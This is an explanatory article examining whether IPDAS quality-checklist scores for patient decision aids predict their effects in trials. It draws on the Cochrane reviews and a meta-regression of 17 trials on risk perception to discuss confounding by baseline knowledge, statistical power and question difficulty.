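# Do IPDAS checklist scores predict whether patient decision aids work?

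## What IPDAS scores measure and what a decision aid should achieve

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for people facing a particular medical decision with more than one reasonable option. It sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps readers work out which of those matter most to them. It does not recommend an option, and it is meant to supplement a conversation with a clinician. Since 2003, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, a volunteer network of researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers, has developed criteria for judging the quality of these aids. Some governments now use the criteria. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) reports that Washington State began certifying aids against them in 2016, giving extra legal protection to clinicians who use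 certified aids, and that Norway's health department applies them to aids on its national platform.

Whether to have a PSA test is one such decision. The test measures prostate-specific antigen in the blood and can point to prostate cancer before a man has symptoms. Early detection may help him, but he may also get a raised result when he has no cancer, or be treated for a slow-growing tumour that would never have troubled him and have to live with the side effects. Men can sensibly choose differently, depending on whether they are more afraid of cancer or of side effects such as incontinence. After using a decision aid, a man should know what the test can and cannot do, have a fair idea of how likely each outcome is, and make a choice that fits his own priorities.

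An IPDAS score describes the decision aid, but these effects would occur in the patient who reads it. We need evidence to tell whether the score predicts them well, and it helps to see first how the score came about.

### From an expert vote to a number out of 100

In 1999 there were about 15 decision aids, all from academic institutions. By 2006 there were more than 500, and some cited no evidence or leaned towards one option. Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues (2006) responded in *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* with a Delphi process, in which participants vote in rounds and see the group's earlier ratings before they vote again. In the first round, 122 people from 14 countries (77 researchers, 21 patients, 14 policy makers and 10 practitioners) rated the importance of 80 criteria, grouped into 12 dimensions, on a scale from 1 to 9. The organisers weighted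 the medians so that the four groups counted equally, and they added three criteria in response to comments from the first round. In the second round, 104 of the 122 participants voted again, and the 74 criteria out of 83 with a median of 7 or more became the IPDAS checklist.

Trials had already shown that decision aids as a group improve on ordinary counselling, but researchers knew little about which components were responsible, so the IPDAS collaboration put its criteria to a consensus vote. Voters read summaries of the research on each dimension, and the criteria with the most empirical support got the highest ratings. But voters judged only how important each criterion was for the quality of an aid. They weren't asked to estimate how much it adds to a patient's knowledge, and for many criteria that effect was unknown. Researchers tended to give lower ratings than the other groups, which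 Elwyn and colleagues attributed partly to their awareness of how hard it is to get supporting evidence.

The IPDAS checklist records only whether an aid meets each criterion, which does not yield a score that can rank aids, and some criteria did not apply to every aid. Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues (2009) therefore turned the checklist into a rating instrument, IPDASi, in *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies*. They rewrote the items and dropped those that applied only to websites. The resulting version 3 has 47 items in 10 dimensions.

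| Dimension | Items | One of the items, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 8 | Describes the harms, side effects or disadvantages of each option |
| Probabilities | 8 | Gives event rates as natural frequencies (such as 3 in 100) |
| Values | 4 | Asks patients which good and bad features matter most to them |
| Decision guidance | 2 | Provides a step-by-step way to make the decision |
| Development | 6 | Developers field-tested the aid with patients facing the decision |
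| Evidence | 5 | Cites the studies behind the information |
| Disclosure | 2 | Gives information about who funded the development |
| Plain language | 1 | Reports a readability level |
| Evaluation | 2 | There is evidence that the aid improves patients' knowledge of the options |
| Test (screening and diagnostic aids only) | 9 | Gives the chance of a false positive result |

Raters give each item 1 to 4 points, with no neutral midpoint. A 4 means that the aid addresses the issue clearly and comprehensively, a 3 that it does so with room for improvement, a 2 that it fails to address the issue clearly, and a 1 that it fails totally. The points are then converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where a 1 becomes 0 and a 4 becomes 100. The usual total is the average of the dimension averages. Rating takes about two hours for a leaflet and at least eight for a multimedia website.

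Much of what raters look for is invisible to patients, or nearly so. An aid can score points for its readability level, its update policy or an account of how its developers selected the evidence, even if these appear only in an accompanying document. Of the nine dimensions that apply to a treatment aid, five (development, evidence, disclosure, plain language and evaluation) concern how people made, sourced and tested the aid more than what it tells a reader about the options. There are good reasons to assess these, since undisclosed funding from a drug company is bad whether or not it affects results on a knowledge test. But a funding statement is unlikely to teach a patient anything about false positives, and the total score combines items like this with items about what the aid tells patients.

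The evaluation dimension poses a different problem. Its two items cover evidence that the aid improves knowledge and that it improves the match between what matters to the informed patient and the option chosen. Raters cannot score these items properly unless somebody has evaluated the aid, so an aid can gain points for doing well in a trial. On a treatment aid, moving both items from 1 to 4 raises the total by about 11 points, since the dimension is one of nine. Some of the correlation between total scores and trial results is therefore built in. To avoid this, a test of whether scores predict trial results must leave out these two items or use dimensions that do not contain them.

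Elwyn and colleagues tested IPDASi on 30 aids, and total scores ranged from 33 to 82. Three of the aids dealt with prostate cancer screening. Prosdex, a Cardiff University website with 84 pages and 12 video clips, scored 62.5. A 19-page booklet from Georgetown University scored 46.1, and a guide for African American men from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention scored 32.9. These scores don't measure whether a man would learn more from Prosdex than from the guide, because the raters were researchers who read the materials and their documentation, and no patient took a knowledge test.

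### The short form, the minimum standards and version 5.0

The developers also produced a short form of the full instrument with 19 items, 16 for all aids and three for aids about tests. They picked items that had received the top median of 9 in the 2006 vote and that represented the key ideas of their dimensions. Short and full scores correlated at 0.87, but some correlation is expected because the 19 items are also part of the 47. The short form was designed to help find a minimum acceptable level, not to rank aids.

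That search for a minimum led to another vote. Joseph-Williams, Newcombe and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids*, had 101 people vote in a first round and 87 in a second on whether leaving out an IPDASi item, or doing it badly, would create a risk of harmful bias in patients' decisions. An expert group then sorted the items into three classes, known together as the minimum standards or IPDASi version 4:

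- Qualifying criteria (6) settle whether something is a decision aid at all. It has to describe the health condition, the decision, the options, their positive features and their negative features, and help patients imagine what the options are like to live with.
- Certification criteria (10, of which four apply only to tests) are those whose absence the group judged to carry a high risk of harmful bias. They include equal detail for the good and bad features of each option, the funding source, citations, a date, an update policy and some account of uncertainty.
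- Quality criteria (28) strengthen an aid, but the group did not think that omitting them was dangerous.

An aid must score at least 3 out of 4 on every qualifying and certification item that applies to it to pass. The quality criteria have no pass mark.

*Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions* (Durand, Witt and colleagues, 2015) classes the items that one would most expect to affect patients as quality criteria, so an aid can pass without them. These items are event rates, a common denominator for comparing options and the question about what matters most to the patient. The paper's item-by-item list also shows how 47 items became 44. Three items on imagining the effects of the options were merged into one, and an item on presenting probabilities in a balanced way, to limit framing effects, no longer appears. Certification was designed to screen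 out bias, not to select for what teaches patients most. The standards also don't cover clinical content, so a well-designed aid with wrong numbers could still do well. Joseph-Williams and colleagues say that appraisal of the clinical evidence should complement the standards.

*Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version and reports that a vote by 202 people from 26 countries produced 7 qualifying, 10 essential and 54 enhancing criteria. The labels "essential" and "enhancing" replace "certification" and "quality". According to a policy brief by Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, the proposed changes drew on newer research, including the latest review of trials. The item on uncertainty around probabilities moved from essential to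 enhancing, while use of the best available evidence and involvement of users in development became essential. The Ottawa Patient Decision Aids Group's *IPDAS Versions & Use* lists successive versions with 74, 47, 44 and now 71 criteria, so a high IPDAS score means little unless the reader knows which version the raters used.

### What trials measure in patients

Trials of decision aids usually assign patients at random to an aid or to usual care, which may be general information, a leaflet on another topic or nothing. The Cochrane review of these trials, which is regularly updated, explains how researchers score the results. The definitions here come from the 2017 edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues).

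*Knowledge* is the percentage of factual questions about the options that a patient answers correctly. The questions come from the information in the aid, which is reasonable because they check whether the aid got its content across. But this also means that trials of different aids use different tests. A gain of 15 points on an easy test of a short leaflet may represent less learning than a gain of 10 points on a hard test.

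*Accurate risk perception* is narrower, covering only questions about how likely the outcomes are. An answer counts as accurate when it agrees with the scientific evidence for similar people. A man might know that PSA tests give false alarms and still underestimate how often they do.

*Values-choice congruence* is the degree to which an informed patient's choice fits what that patient says matters most. It is probably the closest of the four to what a decision aid is for, and it is the hardest to measure. Most of the trials pooled in the 2017 review used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Informed Choice. On that scale, a man makes an informed choice if his knowledge score is above the midpoint and his decision to have or skip the test agrees with his attitude towards it. An aid can therefore improve the result by raising more men's knowledge scores above the midpoint, even if it doesn't help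 them clarify their values. Other trials counted only the match, and there is no agreed gold standard.

*Decisional conflict* is how uncertain patients say they are about a choice, including whether they feel uninformed or unclear about their values. It is measured on a 100-point scale, where lower scores are better. Scores of 25 or less are associated with following through on a decision, and scores above 38 with delaying it. Because patients rate themselves, they can feel well informed and be mistaken.

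The option patients choose is a poor measure of whether a decision aid works. In the 2017 edition, men given an aid were somewhat less likely to choose PSA screening than men under usual care (risk ratio 0.88, 10 trials). Whether that is a good result depends on what the men knew and wanted.

### A good average, and what it leaves open

The newest edition of the review, by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Its main averages are these:

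| Outcome | Effect of an aid compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 |
| Accurate risk perception | Risk ratio 1.94 | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Informed values-choice congruence | Risk ratio 1.75 | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Decisional conflict: feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 lower | 58 |
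| Decisional conflict: unclear values (0 to 100) | 7.86 points lower | 6.02 to 9.69 lower | 55 |

A risk ratio of 1.75 means that patients with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. In the 2017 edition, an average of 29 in 100 patients did so under usual care. At that rate, about 51 in 100 would do so with an aid. The reviewers rate the certainty of this result as moderate and of the other four as high. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, attributes the lower rating to the small proportion of trials that measured the match between choices and values in a usable way.

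These are strong results for a leaflet or a website. They show whether having a decision aid beats not having one, but not whether a better-scored aid beats a worse-scored one, because each trial in the pool compares an aid with usual care. Trials comparing one aid with another would test this more directly, but the 2017 reviewers removed 28 trials that compared detailed aids with simple ones, to give the review a clearer focus. They also decided to judge consistency between trials mainly by the direction of the effects, not their size. That rule is sensible for deciding whether aids work, but whether some work better than others depends on the size of the effects.

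An invented example shows the gap. Suppose five trials each test a different PSA aid, and raters have scored all five aids with IPDASi. The last two columns give the knowledge gain over usual care in two hypothetical scenarios.

| Aid | IPDASi score | Gain in world A | Gain in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 45 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 55 | 12 | 15 |
| 4 | 65 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 75 | 20 | 10 |

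The average gain is 12 points in both worlds, close to the real average, so readers of a review that reported only the average could not distinguish between them. In world A the score has *predictive validity*, meaning that it forecasts the outcome it is taken to stand for. A clinic would be right to choose the aid with the highest score in world A, but in world B this would be no better than choosing at random.

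The usual tool for telling such worlds apart is *meta-regression*. It treats each trial as one data point and fits a line through the points, usually giving more weight to the more precise trials:

gain = a + b × (score − 55)

Here a is the expected gain for an aid that scores 55, and b is the extra gain for each additional point. If the five trials are equally precise, a is 12 in both worlds. The slope b is zero in world B and 0.4 in world A, where ten more IPDASi points go with four more points of knowledge. A real analysis would also report a confidence interval for b, which would normally be very wide with only five trials. If the slope does not differ significantly from zero, the score may be useless as a predictor, or there may have been too few trials to tell.

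A feature that makes the measured effect larger or smaller is called an *effect modifier*. An aid's IPDASi score may be one, but so may how much patients already know under usual care. In the 52 trials pooled for knowledge in the 2017 review, average scores under usual care ranged from 27.0 to 85.2 out of 100. An aid tested against a group that averages 85 can add at most 15 points. For risk perception, the corresponding figure is the *control event rate*, here the share of the comparison group who answer the probability questions correctly. If the best-scored aids were tested on patients who already knew a lot, a real relationship between score and effect could be hidden. If they were tested on patients who knew little, a false one could appear. Randomisation does not prevent this, because it makes the two groups within each trial comparable but does not assign IPDASi scores to trials. A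 comparison across trials is therefore observational, even when each trial is a perfect experiment.

A meta-regression also needs aids that have both a score and a trial, and the scores have to differ. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* rated five aids on the minimum standards, with scores from 42% to 75%, and reported a randomised trial for only one of them. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* covers 51 aids scored on the seven IPDAS 5.0 essential criteria that apply to all aids. The mean was 5.8 out of 7, and 96% of the aids met the criterion on balanced presentation. A criterion that nearly every aid meets can explain hardly any of the difference in results between aids, though it may still be an excellent rule for developers.

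### What the 2009 study established

Elwyn and colleagues, who developed IPDASi, tested whether the instrument measures consistently. Eight trained raters scored the 30 aids, with two raters for each aid. The intraclass correlation for the total score, which measures how far differences in scores reflect differences between aids rather than between raters, was 0.80, though individual raters still tended to score high or low. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the parts of a scale are related, ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 for the eight raters and from 0.50 to 0.81 when calculated from the dimension averages. Each dimension correlated positively with the total, at 0.31 to 0.68. Elwyn and colleagues concluded that the dimensions are related but capture different aspects of quality.

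IPDASi has reasonable reliability and internal consistency. Both are useful for prediction, because noise in a score weakens its observed correlation with other measures. At a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 with some outcome would fall only to about 0.45. But neither property is evidence that IPDASi scores correlate with any outcome. Two raters can agree perfectly that a leaflet names its funder and reports its reading level, and aids that do one may usually do the other, even if neither feature helps patients learn anything.

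The instruments' developers already knew this in 2006, when they separated the "internal quality" of an aid from its impact on patients and called for a validated way to measure each. In 2009, once they had a measure of internal quality, they listed the link to outcomes among the opportunities for further work. They proposed testing whether low scores on the probabilities dimension are associated with poor patient knowledge of probabilities in controlled trials. This test is well chosen because it matches one part of the score with the outcome that part should affect, and it avoids the evaluation items that would reward an aid for its own trial results.

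## Seventeen trials of how well patients know the probabilities

Gentles, Stacey and colleagues (2013) ran that test four years later in *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge*, as part of a broader attempt to explain why some aids improved patients' knowledge of probabilities much more than others. This knowledge had improved in every trial that measured it, but the share of correct answers barely rose in some trials and grew fivefold in one. Nobody could predict how much a given aid would help. The team examined three possible explanations, one of which was a low score on the probabilities dimension of IPDASi.

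The researchers began with the 86 trials in the 2011 edition of the Cochrane review. They looked for trials that compared an aid that gave probabilities with something that did not, and that recorded how many patients in each group correctly answered questions about those probabilities. Fourteen trials had published such results, and the investigators of three others supplied unpublished ones. Across the 17 trials, patients whose aid gave probabilities were 1.80 times as likely as the other patients to answer correctly (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 2.16). I², which estimates how much of the variation between trials goes beyond chance, was 87%.

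Gentles and colleagues tested only three explanations, because testing many on 17 trials would almost certainly have produced a spurious finding. One was what the control group had received, which ranged from ordinary care to information about outcomes without any probabilities. This made no detectable difference to the results (P = 0.11). The other two were the aid's probabilities score and, for the patients, the control event rate.

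The score is a good candidate predictor because all eight of its items concern things a patient can see. As Elwyn and colleagues worded them, the items cover whether the aid gives outcome probabilities and specifies the patients they apply to, the event rates and the time period. They also cover whether readers can compare options on the same denominator, and whether the aid conveys uncertainty, shows the probabilities in more than one way, and presents them in a balanced way to limit framing effects. Two trained raters scored each aid on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Gentles and colleagues could not obtain one aid, on prenatal genetic testing, so this part of the analysis uses 16 trials. Scores ran from 33 to 100, a wide enough range to reveal a relationship if there is one.

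### What the score predicted on its own

For example, in one of the 17 trials, *The Effect Of An Illustrated Pamphlet Decision-Aid* (Schapira and VanRuiswyk, 2000), 257 men at a veterans' hospital in Milwaukee received one of two pamphlets about prostate cancer screening, chosen at random. Both pamphlets described the disease, the tests and the possible benefits of screening. Only the decision aid had a drawing of 100 male figures, which showed 10 men with abnormal test results (3 with cancer and 7 with false alarms) and 1 more whose cancer the tests missed. At the end of the same visit, the men answered 18 closed-ended questions, including one on how often screening misses a cancer. Of the men with the decision aid, 70% picked the right answer, 1 in 100, compared with 49% of the men with the other pamphlet.

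The risk ratio is 70 divided by 49, or about 1.4. Gentles and colleagues used the *odds ratio* for their regressions. Among men with the aid, 70 were right for every 30 who were wrong, which gives odds of 2.3. For the other men, the odds were 49 to 51, or 0.96. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, about 2.4, and it would be 1 if the aid had no effect. The regressions use its natural logarithm, ln(OR), which is zero when there is no effect. Results also varied least between trials on this scale (I² of 71%).

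The fitted line for the score was:

ln(OR) = 0.25 + 0.013 × score

The predicted log odds ratio is 0.68 at a score of 33 (an odds ratio of about 2.0) and 1.55 at a score of 100 (an odds ratio of about 4.7). If 30 in 100 patients would answer correctly without an aid, the line predicts about 46 correct with the worst-scored aid and 67 with the best, a difference that would matter to clinics. The slope is in the direction Gentles and colleagues had predicted. Its P value was 0.037, meaning that if score and effect were unrelated, about 4 in 100 such analyses would give a slope at least this far from zero. The score accounted for about a quarter of the variation between trials (R² = 0.28).

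The slope has a standard error of 0.006, though, so its 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.026. Across that interval, the best-scored aid's odds ratio ranges from practically the same as the worst-scored aid's to more than five times as large.

Individual trials could also be far from the line. Gattellari and Ward's trial of another prostate screening aid found an odds ratio of 10.3, the largest of the 17, but the aid scored 54, for which the line predicts 2.6. Schapira and VanRuiswyk's pamphlet scored 83, for which the line predicts 3.8, but its odds ratio in Gentles and colleagues' table is 2.5. Someone choosing between these two aids by score would have picked the one with about a quarter of the other's odds ratio. Two aids on preventing stroke in atrial fibrillation both scored 88, but their trials found odds ratios of 3.1 and 6.3. Differences between trials that have nothing to do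 with the score must be large.

### How much patients knew without an aid

Without an aid, between 8% and 77% of patients answered correctly, and this control event rate predicted the effect much better than the score did (P = 0.001, R² = 0.52). The lower the rate, the larger the odds ratio. After a statistical correction described below, the line was:

ln(OR) = 0.88 − 0.466 × ln(control odds)

In Schapira and VanRuiswyk's trial, nearly half the comparison group answered correctly. This line predicts an odds ratio of 2.5 for that trial, which matches the result. In Gattellari and Ward's trial, 10% of the comparison group answered correctly, and the line predicts 6.5. The trial found 10.3, so the prediction is too low, but it is far closer than the 2.6 predicted from the checklist score.

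Gentles and colleagues then put both predictors into one regression to test whether the score still helped once baseline knowledge was taken into account. The control event rate remained significant (P = 0.018), but the score did not (P = 0.561). Together they explained 54% of the variation, hardly more than the control event rate had explained alone. In the abstract, Gentles and colleagues report the P value of 0.037 and call the score a potential effect modifier but leave out this joint regression, so anyone who reads only the abstract will get too favorable an impression of the score.

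The table below lists the trials by score. The percentages for the aid groups are approximate because they come from multiplying the control rate by the risk ratio.

| Decision | Probabilities score | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental treatment | 33 | 77% | 90% | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer gene testing | 33 | 66% | 74% | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer surgery | 38 | 58% | 78% | 2.5 |
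| Colorectal cancer screening | 46 | 54% | 71% | 2.1 |
| Prostate cancer screening (Gattellari and Ward) | 54 | 10% | 53% | 10.3 |
| Chemotherapy for breast cancer | 58 | 37% | 57% | 2.3 |
| Hormone therapy, trial 1 | 63 | 30% | 41% | 1.6 |
| Storing one's own blood before heart surgery | 67 | 8% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Hormone therapy, trial 2 | 75 | 46% | 71% | 2.9 |
| Hormone therapy, trial 3 | 75 | 43% | 64% | 2.3 |
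| Prostate cancer screening (Schapira and VanRuiswyk) | 83 | 47% | 68% | 2.5 |
| Atrial fibrillation, trial 1 | 88 | 24% | 67% | 6.3 |
| Atrial fibrillation, trial 2 | 88 | 16% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Lung transplant in cystic fibrosis | 92 | 29% | 66% | 4.7 |
| Mammography at age 70 | 96 | 22% | 58% | 4.7 |
| Statins in type 2 diabetes | 100 | 18% | 61% | 6.9 |
| Prenatal genetic testing | not scored | 32% | 65% | 3.9 |

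In the trials of the four lowest-scored aids, an average of 64% of the comparison group already answered correctly, compared with 22% in the trials of the five highest-scored aids. Effects tend to be larger when baseline knowledge is low, so the high-scored aids would have looked more effective even if their scores made no difference. Statisticians call this distortion by a third factor *confounding*.

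A few correlations show how much of the association could come from this. They are not in the paper; they are a fresh calculation from its table, with every trial counted equally instead of weighted by precision. Across the 16 scored trials, score and ln(OR) correlate at 0.49. Score and baseline knowledge (as log-odds) correlate at −0.59, and baseline knowledge and ln(OR) at −0.71. If the score had no connection with the effect except through baseline knowledge, it should still correlate with the effect at about −0.59 × −0.71 = 0.42. The observed 0.49 is only slightly higher. The *partial correlation*, which is what remains between score and effect when baseline knowledge is held constant, works out as:

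(0.49 − 0.42) / √((1 − 0.59²) × (1 − 0.71²)) ≈ 0.13

Leaving out the weights does not seem to change the results much. Squaring 0.49 and −0.71 gives 0.24 and 0.51, close to the 0.28 and 0.52 that Gentles and colleagues found with weights. The P value of 0.561 in their joint regression corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.16 in absolute value.

The aid groups' results show the same problem. If the check that Elwyn and colleagues had proposed were taken literally, the score would fail it, because patients who read higher-scored aids gave fewer correct answers (a correlation of about −0.39, again from the table). About 78% answered correctly after the four lowest-scored aids and 58% after the five highest-scored. The readers of the low-scored aids started out ahead, either because they knew more or because they faced easier questions, so the difference doesn't show that good displays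 of probabilities confuse people. A comparison of scores with outcomes therefore has to account for where the patients started, which is hard to do well with so few trials.

### Sixteen trials cannot settle it

The partial correlation of 0.13 is only weak evidence against a relationship, because with 16 trials its 95% interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.60. The low end would mean that better-scored aids do noticeably worse than others at the same baseline, and the high end would mean that the score is one of the most useful things to know about an aid. Even the simple correlation of 0.49 has an interval from about zero to 0.79. These intervals treat the 16 trials as a random sample of similar trials, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

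The main reason Gentles and colleagues give for not dismissing the score is low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a relationship that exists. In a regression with two predictors and 16 trials, the partial correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant. The true value would have to be about 0.67 to give an 80% chance of a significant result. Few single features of a leaflet or website are likely to be that closely related to how much patients learn, given how much trials differ in other ways.

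Measurement error in the score makes it harder to detect any link with the trial results. Elwyn and colleagues estimated that even IPDASi's total, averaged over two raters whose rating habits are known, carries an error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. A single dimension has fewer items over which errors can cancel out. When a regression includes two related predictors, noise in one tends to shift some of its apparent effect to the other. Chance error in the control event rate would also make the score look less predictive here, because the adjustment would be incomplete and the low-scored aids would keep part of the advantage of having readers who started from a higher level.

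The result also depends heavily on one trial. Without Gattellari and Ward's trial, the correlation between score and effect rises from 0.49 to 0.72, and the partial correlation rises from 0.13 to 0.47. The partial correlation between baseline knowledge and effect shrinks from −0.60 to −0.26, so the score becomes the stronger predictor. Nothing in the table justifies removing the trial, and its combination of an unremarkable score and an extremely low control event rate helps to separate the two explanations. But the conclusion is not firm, because removing one trial can reverse it. Even without this trial, the interval for the score's partial correlation includes zero (−0.08 to 0.80).

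When trials are grouped by baseline, the percentage of the comparison group who answered correctly, higher-scored aids had larger effects in only one of three groups. In five trials with baselines of 43% to 58%, the scores ranged from 38 to 83, but the odds ratios all fell between 2.1 and 2.9 and showed no sign of rising with the score. In another five, with baselines of 22% to 37%, the two aids that scored about 60 had odds ratios of 1.6 and 2.3, while the three that scored 88 or more had odds ratios of 4.7 to 6.3, as one would expect from a valid score. In the four trials with the lowest baselines, the lowest-scored aid had the largest effect.

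The correlation also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. Gattellari and Ward's booklet raised correct answers from 10% to 53%, and one of the atrial fibrillation aids raised them from 24% to 67%. Both gains are 43 percentage points, but the odds ratios are 10.3 and 6.3. Measured in percentage points, the gain correlates with the score at about 0.65, or about 0.45 after adjustment for baseline log-odds (interval −0.09 to 0.78). Both are considerably higher than 0.13, and a clinic may well care more about how many extra patients get the answer right than about odds ratios. However, percentage points have a ceiling, and the lowest-scored aids generally had the least room to improve. Gentles and colleagues had a reasonable case for using ln(OR), because the trials varied least on that scale and the slope against baseline was the least significant. The sensitivity to scale is another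 reason not to treat P = 0.561 as proof that the score is irrelevant.

Gentles and colleagues conclude that their results give "tentative support" to the predictive validity of the probabilities dimension. They note that significance was borderline and disappeared in the joint regression, and they ask for more trials. They also draw on evidence from outside the regression. A review of evidence on risk communication supports individual items, and the 2011 Cochrane review found larger effects for aids that gave probabilities in numbers than for those that used words. This evidence gives reason to expect that some of the features in the score matter, but it doesn't show that the sum of eight ratings ranks aids correctly, since one strong item among several weak ones could produce the same findings.

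"Tentative" still seems a little generous. The only significant result in favour of the score comes from a regression that leaves out the control event rate, the best predictor in the data. That result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three explanations, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The control event rate meets that threshold easily. However, with such low power, the score would probably lose significance in the joint regression even if it had a moderate effect of its own. The data fit a useless score and a fairly useful one about equally well. But they do rule out treating the simple slope, which rises from an odds ratio of 2.0 to one of 4.7, as the benefit to expect from a better-scored aid.

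### What the control event rate measures

Gentles and colleagues interpret the control event rate as patients' baseline knowledge, and suggest that aids work best where people know least. That is plausible, because someone who already knows a figure can't learn it from an aid. But the rate is the percentage of correct answers to a particular set of questions, so it also depends on how hard those questions are.

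Guessing alone can produce the pattern. Suppose that 10% of patients know a figure without an aid and 50% know it after reading one. If they have to write the figure down, and nobody guesses correctly, the odds ratio is 9. If they instead have to pick one of three answers, and everyone who doesn't know picks at random, 40% of the comparison group and 67% of the aid group will be right, and the odds ratio falls to 3. Patients learned the same amount in both cases, but the easier question raised the control event rate and lowered the measured effect.

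The two prostate trials suggest that this problem occurs in practice. They concern the same decision, but 47% of the comparison group answered correctly in one and 10% in the other. Part of the gap may be because the men in Milwaukee came from a different population than those in Gattellari and Ward's trial. But it is hard to believe that almost half of the Milwaukee comparison group knew the false-negative rate of a combined screening strategy when their pamphlet did not mention it. Some probably chose 1 in 100 because it looked like the most plausible of the answers offered.

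Question difficulty could also be related to the score. A team whose aid gives exact event rates may test patients on those rates, while a team whose aid says "a small chance" may ask whether the chance is small. The first team's trial would have a high probabilities score, a hard test and a low control event rate, and the second team's would have the opposite. Gentles and colleagues list several ways in which questions can differ, including the number of answer options, whether patients may say they are unsure, and how narrow the ranges are. They could not analyse these differences because most trial reports did not describe the questions. If teams do work this way, adjusting for the control event rate is still right, because it removes a difference in the tests that would otherwise look like a difference in the aids. But the result would reflect how researchers write tests, and a clinic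 could not infer from it that its least informed patients will gain most.

The control result also appears on both sides of the regression, because the logarithm of the odds ratio is the aid group's log-odds minus the control group's. Suppose the true rates of correct answers are 30% without the aid and 50% with it, which gives an odds ratio of 2.3. With only 50 control patients, chance could easily bring the observed control rate down to 24% or up to 36%. If the aid group's rate stayed at 50%, the odds ratio would be 3.2 with the lower control rate and 1.8 with the higher one. Across many such trials, low control rates would go with large effects even though nothing real connected them.

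Sharp and colleagues (1996), in *The relation between treatment benefit and underlying risk in meta-analysis*, called the usual form of this analysis flawed and warned that it can be seriously misleading, especially when trials are small or true baselines differ little. Gentles and colleagues applied a correction for this problem, and the slope became slightly steeper, from −0.436 to −0.466. If chance error had created the slope, the correction should have flattened it. True baselines also differed a great deal in these trials, so chance error accounts for less of the spread. The relationship between control rate and effect is therefore probably not a product of chance error in the control groups. The correction does not account for differences in question difficulty, because these change the true control rate and not just the observed one.

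The shared term does not affect the score's coefficient. Once the control rate is in the regression, that coefficient is the same whether the outcome is the odds ratio or the aid group's log-odds of answering correctly. The joint regression is therefore a sensible test of whether patients with a better-scored aid gave more correct answers than patients with a worse-scored one, in trials whose comparison groups did equally well.

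Sharp and colleagues preferred instead to use patient characteristics measured at the start of each trial. Schapira and VanRuiswyk tested the men before handing out the pamphlets. The two groups averaged 11.7 and 11.4 correct answers out of 18 beforehand, and 15.0 and 14.1 afterwards. Using a measure like this would remove the shared term, but trials would still differ in how hard their questions were unless they used a common test. The outcome is also narrow. The pamphlet raised correct answers on the false-negative question by 21 percentage points, but its readers finished less than one question ahead on the whole survey. They also took the survey during the same visit in which they read the pamphlet, so some may have remembered a number without having thought about what it meant for them.

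### Whether newer trials would be enough

More trials have appeared since 2009. The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* also pooled 17 trials for accurate risk perception, but not the same 17. The reviewers had dropped comparisons of detailed with simple aids, which removed at least three of the trials in the table (Schapira and VanRuiswyk's, the one on prenatal testing and one of those on hormone therapy). The 2024 edition has 25 trials with 7,796 participants. Anyone repeating the analysis would first have to obtain and score the newer aids. They could also include the excluded trials, since the comparison groups in those trials received no probabilities.

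With 25 scored trials and baseline knowledge in the model, a partial correlation would need to be about 0.55 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, or 0.67 with 16 trials. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same reliability would take about 86 trials.

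## Thirty trial-tested decision aids scored against the minimum standards

Two years before Gentles and colleagues published their regression, Joseph-Williams, Newcombe and colleagues, the group preparing the minimum standards, reported a much stronger link between IPDASi scores and trial results. In *Toward Minimum Standards for the Certification of Patient Decision Aids* (2011), they correlated total IPDASi scores, averaged over two raters, with the effects the aids had shown in trials. They presented the result at a conference in Chicago, together with the expert vote that produced the standards.

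A trial was eligible if it measured at least one of five outcomes: knowledge, accurate risk perception, the match between preferences and choice, participation in the decision, or satisfaction with the decision process. Thirty-one aids were eligible, and the researchers obtained 26. For accurate risk perception, the correlation between the aids' rank by score and their rank by effect was 0.8 (P = 0.02). No other correlation was significant, but all except one were positive, and Joseph-Williams and colleagues took this as support for the view that higher-scoring aids do better in trials.

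### How much a correlation of 0.8 is worth here

The abstract does not give the number of aids behind each correlation, but the P value allows an estimate. If all 26 aids had contributed to the correlation of 0.8, P would have been about one in a million. The reported P of 0.02 fits about eight aids, or seven to nine allowing for rounding, if the test was two-sided. With eight aids, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.96.

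It also had the lowest P value of the five correlations. If scores were unrelated to all five outcomes and the correlations were independent, there would be a 10% chance that at least one reached P = 0.02. The positive signs add little evidence. Under the same assumptions, four or more of the five correlations would be positive 19% of the time, and outcomes measured in the same trials tend to move together, which makes matching signs even more likely.

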